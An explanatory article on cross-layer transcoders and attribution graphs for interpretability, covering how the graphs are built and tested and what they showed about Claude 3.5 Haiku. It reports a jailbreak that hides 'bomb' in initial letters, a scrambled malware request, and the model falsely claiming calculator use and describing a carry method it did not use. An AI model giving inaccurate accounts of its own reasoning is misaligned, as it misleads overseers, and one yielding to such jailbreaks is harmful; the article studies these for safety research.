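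Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder for an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder achieved a substantially lower loss, which suggests that the layers have much in common. But the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute to reach a given loss. Most features were strongest at one layer and weakened in the layers before and after it, often gradually. Their directions also changed from layer to layer, even where the features remained strong. This fits the idea that the model builds a feature over several layers, though the model could also compute the feature once and then amplify it.

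Crosscoders can also compare two models. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with a million features on two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, from before and after fine-tuning. Between four and five thousand features were specific to each version, but most of these were hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these exclusive features tend to be more polysemantic and active on more inputs than shared ones.

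A feature that reads from every layer is hard to use in circuit analysis, because its activation may depend on layers after the effect a researcher wants to explain. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tried versions in which each feature reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. One of these, the cross-layer transcoder, predicts MLP outputs and became the basis of Anthropic's attribution graphs. With such features, a researcher can trace an effect at layer 10 back to a feature at layer 1 without going through a copy of the feature at every layer in between. The original model may still have used those layers to maintain or change the feature, and Lindsey and colleagues warned that the simpler causal account probably differs from the model's actual computation.

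## March 2025: how an attribution graph is built

To build an attribution graph, researchers train a CLT, use it to rewrite what a model computes on one prompt, and draw the connections between the active features. They then check the graph by changing features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on 18L, an 18-layer research model, with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model gives a probability of 99 per cent to the continuation "DAG", which is a single token, so it has to produce all three letters in one step. Because the organisation is fictional, the model presumably constructs the acronym instead of recalling it.

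### Training the cross-layer transcoder

If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of the CLT features that read from it are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

JumpReLU returns zero when its input is below a threshold and otherwise returns the input unchanged. With a threshold of 1.0, an input of 0.9 gives 0 and an input of 1.4 gives 1.4.

A feature has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ therefore adds up contributions from all layers so far:

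ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

The estimate for layer 3, for example, combines features from layers 1, 2 and 3. This takes many parameters. 18L has 17 layers with an MLP, so its CLT needs nine times as many decoder vectors as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features.

Researchers train the features of all layers together. If y_ℓ is the true MLP output, training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

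The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, summed over all features in all layers. W_dec,i is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose.

*One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post that rebuilds the method on a small scale, explains the form of the penalty. If the penalty didn't include decoder length, the CLT could lower it by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector, which would leave the output unchanged. The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1, so increasing the activation of a feature that is already strongly active barely raises the penalty. The penalty therefore depends mainly on whether a feature is active at all.

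Ameisen and colleagues wanted the CLT to reach its outputs the way the original MLPs do and to have few connections between features, but neither term in the training loss rewards either property.

The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for 18L, an 18-layer language model, had 10 million features. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent, with an average of 88 features active per token. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens, but its error was still 21.7 per cent, with 235 features active per token. A graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore has more nodes to read and leaves out more of the model's computation.

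The researchers also used a Claude model to score how interpretable the features were. In one test, they gave it texts that activate each of two features and had it pick which of the two a new text belonged to. In the other, they gave it two prompts that differed in one respect and had it pick which one had activated a given feature. Larger CLTs scored better on both tests, and CLTs scored better than per-layer transcoders. But a rough idea of a feature is often enough to tell it from another, so a good score doesn't mean the feature's label is exact.

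### Replacing the MLPs

A trained CLT can replace the model's MLPs. At each layer, this replacement model computes the CLT features from the MLP's input, then overwrites the MLP's output with the CLT's estimate. Attention works as usual. Any error in an early layer changes the inputs to later layers, and the CLT was not trained on such altered inputs.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model for 18L on short texts like those used in pretraining. To exclude easy cases, they kept only those in which 18L predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's top token matched 18L's in 50 per cent of cases. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features did worse, as did a version that kept only strongly active neurons.

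This is a demanding test, because one mistake anywhere in the network can change the answer. Still, on about half of prompts like these, tracing the replacement model would explain the wrong prediction. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build each graph from a corrected version, called the local replacement model, which they make anew for each prompt.

### Correcting the errors on one prompt

The local replacement model starts from a normal run of the original model on the prompt. It uses the CLT in place of the MLPs, but takes the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators (the numbers that rescale the stream before each layer) from the original run. It also adds an error term at every token position and layer:

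error = true MLP output − CLT estimate

Both quantities come from the original run, so the error term is a fixed vector. With these corrections, every activation and logit matches the original model's exactly.

The match is guaranteed, so it doesn't measure the quality of the CLT. If no CLT feature ever fired, the error terms would equal the MLP outputs and the match would still be perfect. The match also holds only while nothing changes. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. Only interventions can test whether the two models still agree after a feature changes, which is a question of mechanistic faithfulness.

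The resulting local replacement model is much simpler. It amounts to one large network that spans all the tokens in the prompt, with the active features as its units and the error terms as constant inputs. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node. Embedding nodes represent the tokens of the prompt, and feature nodes represent CLT features, each at a token position where it is active. Error nodes represent the error terms. Output nodes represent the most likely next tokens, enough to cover 95 per cent of the probability, up to ten. On the acronym prompt, "DAG" alone has more than 95 per cent of the probability, so there is only one output node.

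As with per-layer transcoders, the weight of an edge follows from breaking down a feature's pre-activation, the value that enters JumpReLU. This is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the normalised residual stream at its position. That stream is the sum of

- the token's embedding,
- the decoder vectors of earlier features at the same position, multiplied by their activations,
- the error terms of earlier layers, and
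- whatever the attention heads added.

With attention frozen, what a head added is a fixed linear function of the streams at other positions, and those streams break down in the same way. Repeating this removes the attention outputs one layer at a time, until every remaining term starts from an embedding, a feature or an error term. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the terms that start from s add up to

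edge(s → t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ (d_s,ℓ · J_ℓ e_t)

Here a_s is the activation of s, d_s,ℓ is the vector s writes to the MLP output of layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of t. The sum runs from the layer of s to the last layer before t, because t reads the stream before its own layer's MLP writes to it.

J_ℓ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. The vector J_ℓ e_t gives the rate at which the pre-activation of t changes as the residual stream changes at the position of s after layer ℓ. Software normally computes such derivatives through the whole model. Ameisen and colleagues apply a "stop-gradient" to the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators, which makes the software treat them as constants, so only routes through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits remain.

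The Jacobian can also be written as a sum over the routes a vector can take through the layers. At each layer, the vector either stays at its token or moves to another token through an attention head. A "Digital" feature can reach a feature at the final "N" through any head that attends from "N" to "Digital", or through two heads by way of a token in between. The edge between the two features is the sum of all these routes, so it doesn't show which head carried the information.

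Suppose source feature s is in layer 1 with an activation of 2.0, and target feature t is in layer 4. If the decoder vectors of s for layers 1, 2 and 3 contribute dot products of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the edge weight is 2.0 × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 1.2. With per-layer transcoders, as in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), each feature has a single decoder vector, so the sum has one term.

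Edges from embeddings and error nodes have the same form, with the embedding or error vector in place of the activation and decoders. Since the breakdown leaves nothing out, a feature's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation:

h_t = Σ_s edge(s → t)

*One Nonlinearity Left* checked this identity on a toy CLT with eight layers and no attention. The largest discrepancy was about 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. The gradient estimates used with SAEs are not guaranteed to be exact.

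In practice, researchers work backwards from each target. One backward pass gives J_ℓ e_t at every layer and position, and its dot products with all the sources give the target's incoming edges. The computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. On long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the output and compute edges only for the nodes that seem to matter most. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

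Attribution graphs leave out parts of the model's computation. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. The graph shows what information attention heads carried, but not why they attended to a particular token. It also omits inactive features, even when the suppression of one led to the model's answer.

### Influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers need a measure of which nodes matter to the output. They take the absolute value of every edge weight, then divide the weights of each node's incoming edges by their total so that they add up to 1. Each row of the resulting matrix A lists the share of one node's input that comes from each other node.

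Take a graph in which the output gets 0.7 of its input from a feature and 0.3 from an error node. The feature gets 0.8 from a token and 0.2 from an earlier error node. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so the path from the token through the feature to the output has a strength of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Multiplying A by itself gives the strengths of all two-edge paths, A³ covers three-edge paths, and so on. The influence matrix adds them all up:

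B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. For the output, the rows of these matrices are:

| | Feature | Token | Earlier error | Later error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (one edge) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A² (two edges) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0 |
| B (all paths) | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.3 |

The token and the two error nodes have no inputs, so all influence starts with them. The token accounts for 0.56 of it and the errors together for the remaining 0.44. The feature only passes influence on. Edges run from earlier layers to later ones, so the series ends after a finite number of terms and the formula is exact.

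Two scores measure how much of a graph its features explain. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at tokens rather than error nodes, here 0.56. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. In the example, the output has a weight of 1, so the completeness score is (1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8) / 1.7, or about 0.74.

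Influence is a rough measure because it ignores signs. Two edges of +5 and −5 cancel in the pre-activation, yet each counts as half of the node's input. In the acronym graph, the largest edge into one of the "say DAG" features is negative and comes from a feature for "n" at the start of a word. That edge counts the same way in the influence matrix as one that helps produce the answer.

### What cross-layer features gained

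Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer transcoders with CLTs on 260 prompts, and switching to CLTs improved the graph scores more than any other change. In their example graphs for an analogy about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 edges with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. For a prompt that 18L completes with "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, but the completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78.

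Path length can explain why the replacement scores differ so much more than the completeness scores, because longer paths have more chances to reach an error node. If 80 per cent of every node's input came from nodes other than error nodes, 64 per cent of the influence traced back two steps would avoid error nodes, but only 41 per cent would after four steps.

The paths are shorter mainly because a CLT can merge repeated features. In many models, the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer. Each layer reads a rescaled version of the stream, so anything written early fades unless later layers amplify it. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-edge path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph has only a few Copenhagen features, all in layer 1, which write directly to the later layers.

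A single missing feature is less likely to break the shorter path, but Lindsey and colleagues warned that the simpler account may not match the model's computation. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the city and country features then reinforce each other over several layers. These interactions do not appear in the CLT graph.

Sometimes error nodes make up so much of a graph that researchers can't trace the model's behavior. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request that was written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what had activated the refusal features. Such text is rare in the CLT's training data, which probably explains the failure. Safety researchers might also be most interested in tracing how models handle this kind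 of input.

### Pruning

Researchers prune the graph in two steps. They first rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for about 80 per cent of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by that node's influence, and keep the top edges that make up about 98 per cent of the total score. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

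To measure the loss from pruning, they count everything removed as error. The table gives the results for another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The default setting leaves a graph with 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. A person can examine 55 nodes one by one, but other pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

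### Labels and supernodes

Researchers label a feature by looking at texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. Features near the input and output are the easiest to label. Those near the input respond to particular words, and those near the output promote particular tokens. One feature in the acronym graph is active just before the letters "dag" in very different texts, including the Dutch surname Mesdag and the coating material Aquadag. It also promotes "dag" more than any other token, so the researchers labelled it "say DAG". Features in the middle layers are harder to label. One is active on the first letter of strings of capitals that don't seem to be acronyms, and the researchers tentatively labelled it as suppressing acronyms.

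Many features do nearly the same job. For example, three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different spellings and contexts. On this prompt, only the word's first letter, D, matters, and all three have positive edges to the same later features. The researchers group such features into a single supernode.

One reason for the duplicates is feature splitting, in which a CLT learns several narrow features instead of one general one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In a CLT with 300,000 features, one feature was active on six of the prompts. In the largest CLT, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt. Adding features reduces the reconstruction error but leaves researchers with more grouping to do by hand.

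The edge from supernode S to supernode T is a weighted average over the members of T:

edge(S → T) = Σ_t w_t · (share of t's input from S) / Σ_t w_t

The weight w_t is the share of t's input that comes from outside T. Suppose T has two members. The first gets 0.5 of its input from S and none from inside T. The second gets 0.1 from S, 0.1 from elsewhere outside T and 0.8 from the first member. A plain average would give the edge from S to T a value of 0.3. The weighted average is (1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 1.2, or about 0.43. It is higher because the second member gets most of its input from the first and so counts for less.

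Researchers choose the groups by hand, and the right choice depends on the prompt. Members of a group should promote each other and affect later nodes in the same direction. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. Some groups are loose. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", their "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

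When features are grouped into supernodes, the acronym graph has three main paths. "Digital" leads to features that promote D as the next letter, "Analytics" to features that promote A in second place, and "Group" to features that promote G in third. These feed the "say DAG" features, partly through a "say DA_" group, and the "say DAG" features feed the output. Other features activate partway through an acronym that starts with N. The word "National" has little influence, perhaps because it mainly affects where the attention heads read from.

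The diagram with three paths is the researchers' summary of a more complicated graph. In the published edges into one "say DA_" feature, the "Analytics" supernode accounts for about 25 per cent of the feature's total input, the "Digital" supernode for about 16 per cent and error nodes for 14 per cent. More than a dozen other features supply most of the rest. The researchers didn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagram explains by itself.

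### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

Researchers test a graph by steering features in the original model, but with a CLT, adding a feature's output at every layer it writes to can count an effect twice. Suppose a layer 1 feature adds one unit to the MLP output of layer 2, and the original layer 3 MLP responds by adding another unit. The CLT may have learned to write that second unit to layer 3 directly from the layer 1 feature. If a researcher adds both units while the model runs, the layer 3 MLP still adds its own, for a total of three units instead of two.

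Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the output of every MLP.
2. Choose a last layer for the intervention.
3. Run the model again. Up to the chosen layer, replace each MLP's output with the recorded one plus the change in what the feature writes there.
4. After that layer, let the MLPs compute their outputs as usual.

Attention patterns keep their recorded values. To reverse a feature's activation from 3 to −3, for example, a researcher subtracts 6 times its decoder vector at each layer in the range.

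The MLP outputs up to the chosen layer are fixed in advance, so a change there can't have knock-on effects until after that layer. An alternative, iterative patching, includes those effects by recomputing the features within those layers. But it repeatedly decodes and re-encodes the features, so errors can build up, and it tests individual edges less precisely.

The graph predicts that suppressing an "Analytics" feature will work best if the intervention ends before layer 13. Features that combine the letters of the acronym are in layer 13 and later, and an intervention that extends into those layers keeps those features from passing on the effect. The results agreed with this prediction.

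On the acronym prompt, the researchers reversed the "Group" features, and the probability of "DAG" fell from 99 to 1 per cent. "ADA" rose to 85 per cent, followed by "DAM" at 4 per cent and "DAN" at 3. The graph predicts the loss of the G. The most likely tokens still contained "DA", but "ADA" had those letters in the wrong positions. Reversing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened the "say DA_" group, as expected if both words feed it.

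Another test used the Michael Jordan prompt, which 18L completes with "basketball" with 65 per cent probability. In that graph, the words "plays" and "sport" promote sports in general, while Jordan's name promotes basketball and counts against football. Suppressing either path strongly affected the "basketball" logit but had a smaller effect on the other path, which supports the graph's depiction of the two as parallel.

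These tests are easier to pass than they look, partly because the researchers reported, for each supernode, the range of layers that suppressed the output most. The first step of any path is also nearly certain to pass, because an edge measures the linear effect of one feature's decoders on another's encoder, and with attention frozen, the intervention applies that same effect. Agreement is guaranteed if the last patched layer is the target's own. The tests are therefore useful mainly for checking whether the change goes on to affect later features and the output as the graph predicts.

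Ameisen and colleagues also had to judge how strongly to intervene. Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so they set them to negative multiples of their original activation. At −1 times, the "say _A" supernode, which contains a single feature, had only a minor effect on the acronym, but the effect became visible at −5 times. They suspect that their features play the roles shown in the graph but capture only part of each mechanism, so a stronger intervention is needed to make up for the missing part.

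## What the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku showed

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles ten kinds of task, from recalling facts to refusing harmful requests. They labelled the features and grouped them into supernodes before steering them in the original model, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

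### From Dallas to Austin

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contains both the two-step route and a stored association. Features for Dallas, and to a lesser extent features for the word "state", activate features for Texas. Features for "capital" activate a group of "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" groups then promote "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin" features. Another edge runs directly from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features.

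The supernode labels are approximate. For example, one of the Texas features responds to texts about the state's law and government, and one "say Austin" feature responds to landmarks in central Texas.

The model gives "Austin" a probability of 98 per cent. When Lindsey and colleagues set the Dallas features to −2 times their original activation, the Texas and "say Austin" features turned off, but the "say a capital" features kept at least 88 per cent of their activation. The most likely answers became "Albany" and "Sacramento", the capitals of two other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the most likely next word became "Texas". Both results are consistent with the model working out the state and the need for a capital separately.

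In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They ran similar prompts about other cities, such as Oakland, and noted which features took the place of the Texas ones. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and added the features from the other prompts.

| Features added | Strength | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
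| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

A stored link between Dallas and Austin could not produce "Constantinople", so later parts of the model must be able to use the place these features represent to find its capital. Swapping in places that aren't US states took a much stronger intervention, perhaps because their features fit less well into a circuit that was handling a state. The swap doesn't measure how much of the original 98 per cent came through the Texas features, and the direct edge from Dallas suggests that some of it bypassed them. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that two-step recall and the shortcut operate side by side.

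### A rhyme chosen before the line

In the second case, the model follows the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that predicts one token at a time could write most of the second line without considering the rhyme, then look for a rhyming word only at the end. The researchers expected this and set out to show that the model doesn't plan ahead, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers.

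The graph for "rabbit", the last word of a rhyming couplet, led back to the newline token between the two lines. Features at the end of the first line activate features for words that rhyme with "it", which activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features make the model more likely to output that word.

Lindsey and colleagues first tested this with the second line already written as far as "starving". The model gave "rabbit" a probability of 81 per cent and "habit" 19 per cent. Suppressing the "rabbit" features on the newline raised "habit" to 95 per cent. Suppressing the rhyme features led to "jaguar" and "cobra", which fit the meaning of the line but don't rhyme. When the researchers also added features for an "ee" rhyme, the top answer was "chimpanzee". They also tried steering the model towards "green" at different tokens,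 which worked only at the newline.

The researchers built a graph for "like" to see whether the planned word also influences the words before it. In this graph, the same "rabbit" features promote features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model continued "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit" instead of a comparison.

The researchers had the model write the whole second line 500 times under each condition. Without intervention, 34 per cent of the lines ended in "habit", 34 per cent in "it" and 22 per cent in "rabbit". When they suppressed both planned words and added "green", 73 per cent ended in "green". They also added either "rabbit" or "green" to 25 randomly chosen poems, and report that the line ended in the added word in 70 per cent of cases. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so they seem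 to have counted somewhat generously.

"Planning" here means only that ordinary features for "rabbit" and "habit" become active on the newline, before the model writes either word, and influence what it writes in between. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The CLT may have lacked features for the other planned words, or the model may not always plan. Many of the interventions used about ten times a feature's normal activation, so they are good evidence that these features can redirect a line, but weaker evidence of how much influence the features have at their usual strength.

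### Known names and suppressed features

The explanation in the third case depends on features that are switched off, whereas the Dallas and rabbit graphs explain an answer through active features.

Michael Batkin is a fictitious person. When a user asks which sport he plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises and says it has no record of him. Outside the chat format, the model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a reasonable guess for a system trained to continue text. Training the model to act as an assistant has therefore added something that prevents the guess.

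The graph for the apology centres on a group of "can't answer" features. Much of their input comes from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, which suggests that the model declines questions by default. "Unknown name" features also provide input, and they too seem to be active by default, because generic features for first names help activate them. A weaker path promotes the names of sports.

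If declining is the default, something must turn it off when the user asks about Michael Jordan. An ordinary graph of the answer "Basketball" can't show this, because it includes only active features. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the relevant inactive features are hard to find, because tens of millions of a CLT's features are inactive on any prompt.

A researcher who suspects that a particular inactive feature is relevant can add it to the graph. Its incoming edges still sum to its pre-activation, even though that is too low for the feature to fire. Suppose the assistant features contribute +3 to a "can't answer" feature and features for a known person contribute −4. The total is −1, so the feature stays off, and the edges show that the known-person features are suppressing it.

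To find such features, the researchers compared pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, here whether the name is known, and looked at features active on at least one of them. The "can't answer" features were active on the Batkin prompt but weak or absent on the Jordan prompt. When the researchers traced the inputs to these features on the Jordan prompt, they found negative edges from features for Michael Jordan and from "known answer" features, which are active when the assistant gets a question it can probably answer. This method depends on choosing a good comparison. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search for inactive features that turn on when a single active feature is removed.

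Steering mostly supported this account. On the Batkin prompt, the probability of starting a refusal was 99.7 per cent. When Lindsey and colleagues raised the "known answer" features, it fell to 9 per cent, and the model's top answer became "Chess". Suppressing the "unknown name" features reduced the probability of a refusal to 1 per cent. But raising them on the Jordan prompt never caused a refusal. Even at 20 times their maximum normal activation, "Basketball" still had a probability of 99 per cent. The "unknown name" features therefore seem necessary for the refusal on the Batkin prompt but not sufficient to cause one on the Jordan prompt. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

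The same circuit may explain some false answers. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Several of the "known answer' features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When the same question was about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the features were inactive and the model declined to answer, but it invented an answer when the researchers turned them on. The features may therefore respond to a familiar name even when the model cannot name any of the person's papers.

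Comparing prompts also helped explain how the model responded to an attempt to get around its safety training. The user hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of a phrase, and the model spells it out and starts to give instructions before it refuses. The graphs for this prompt couldn't show why the refusal came so late. The researchers compared them with the graph for a direct request, where features for making a bomb were active on the user's words. These features were missing when the model had just spelled out the word. Turning on one of them at that point could make the model refuse immediately.

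The model can also say that it doesn't know something it does know. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2025), a collection of preliminary results, Isaac Kauvar describes telling Claude 3.5 Haiku that it is a preschool student and asking for the square root of 27. The model replies "I don't know!" and suggests playing with blocks. Without that instruction, or when told that it is a graduate student, it correctly answers 3√3.

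In the graph, "preschool student" activates features for children of that age, then features for role-playing as a child, which increase the activity of "I don't know" features. A feature for problems that can't easily be solved also contributes, but it is active for the graduate student as well, so it isn't enough to cause a refusal. It is inactive for the square root of 25, which the model answers as the preschooler. Increasing the feature's activity on that question made the model more likely to decline in that role. This was one graph, which Anthropic asked readers to treat like a colleague's early results at a lab meeting, but it shows that "I don't know" features don't always reflect whether the model can answer.

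### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when given the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Arithmetic is useful for testing feature labels because researchers can run every possible case. Ameisen and colleagues recorded each feature's activation at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On a grid with one number on each axis, a feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for particular last digits appears as a regular pattern of points.

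In one path, features for the approximate size of the two numbers activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. In another path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The paths meet in features for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95. (The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.)

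The features for pairs of digits work like entries in an addition table, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs something like them. Before its threshold, a feature that reads directly from the two numbers has the value f(a) + g(b), where f and g are the contributions of the first and second number. A general "sum is 5" feature would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

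[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4. One step is therefore not enough to recognise a sum in general. An intermediate step is needed, in which features respond to particular combinations, and a later feature can then collect the combinations that give the same result.

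Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each group by reversing its activation. Suppressing the features for either last digit weakened the rest of the last-digit path but left the "near 92" feature mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size did the opposite. This is good evidence that the model computes the two properties separately.

The changes in the answer were harder to explain. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98. That would make sense if the model added the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Suppressing the "ends in 9" features should then have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Both results keep the tens digit and change the last one, as the two-path account predicts. The double-counting explanation fits only the first result, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into it.

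The 6-and-9 feature is also active in texts with no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, the model has to predict the year of publication, which is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is stronger evidence for the feature's label than another arithmetic prompt would be, because the last digit changed as expected in a text that looks so different.

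When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating human explanations, a separate process from the one by which it learned to do them.

Even in this simple setting, the researchers at first mislabeled a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They thought it represented any sum ending in 5, because a 5 so often came next in the texts that activated it. They corrected the label after plotting the feature's activity over all 10,000 sums. They can't check features such as those involved in refusals this way, because there is no complete set of cases to plot.

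### Where the graphs failed

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the share is hard to quantify, and it reflects their own judgement on prompts they chose themselves. Even in the successful cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The graphs failed on different prompts for different reasons. For the scrambled malware request described earlier, error nodes hid where the refusal came from. On other prompts, such as multiple-choice questions, the important step is where the model attends, which the graphs take as given and do not explain.

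Feature splitting can hide a mechanism that several prompts share. The twelve prompts completed with "during" shared no single "say during" feature, so a researcher who compared their graphs feature by feature could conclude that the model uses a different mechanism each time. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the overlap they find between prompts as a lower bound. Splitting can also leave gaps in what a general feature covers. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities that is inactive for New York and Los Angeles because narrower features represent those two.

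Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can often spot the main mechanism in a short prompt's graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, with further time for testing. Anthropic notes that current models write chains of reasoning thousands of words long, and that analysing those would require better methods and perhaps help from AI.

Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs and acknowledge that the sample is biased. One well-tested poem shows that the model can choose a rhyme in advance, but not how often it does so or whether other models do. The choice of cases also favours mechanisms that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) captures well and that people recognise easily, so the quarter of attempts that succeeded may not resemble the rest.

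Not finding a mechanism in a graph is also only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. In another case, the model claimed to have used a calculator to find the cosine of 23,423, although it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, which suggests that the model guessed, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't rule out a computation that their features didn't capture. Likewise, they say that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

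## Open tools, replications and the cost of larger models

Researchers outside Anthropic could not reproduce its graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku because the model is closed. In May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that builds attribution graphs for open-weight models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it as Anthropic fellows, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Other groups have since built their own tools, trained transcoders for more models and tested the method on a known mechanism.

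### Libraries and released transcoders

The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lets a user choose a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt. It then computes and prunes the graph, displays it in a browser for labelling and grouping, and lets the user steer features to test the result. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they imitate, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them only when needed. Tracing Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, therefore takes a GPU with only 15 gigabytes of memory, which Google's Colab service offers for free. Larger models need up to 40 gigabytes.

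Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, runs the library for people who don't want to write code. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey et al., August 2025) reported that the site's users had made more than 7,000 graphs. The same month, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced that users could also steer features and supernodes from the graph.

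The non-profit research group EleutherAI wrote the libraries Attribute, which builds graphs, and clt-training, which trains CLTs on few GPUs. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) combines CLT training, automatic labelling and a graph viewer in one package, which uses circuit-tracer to compute the graphs.

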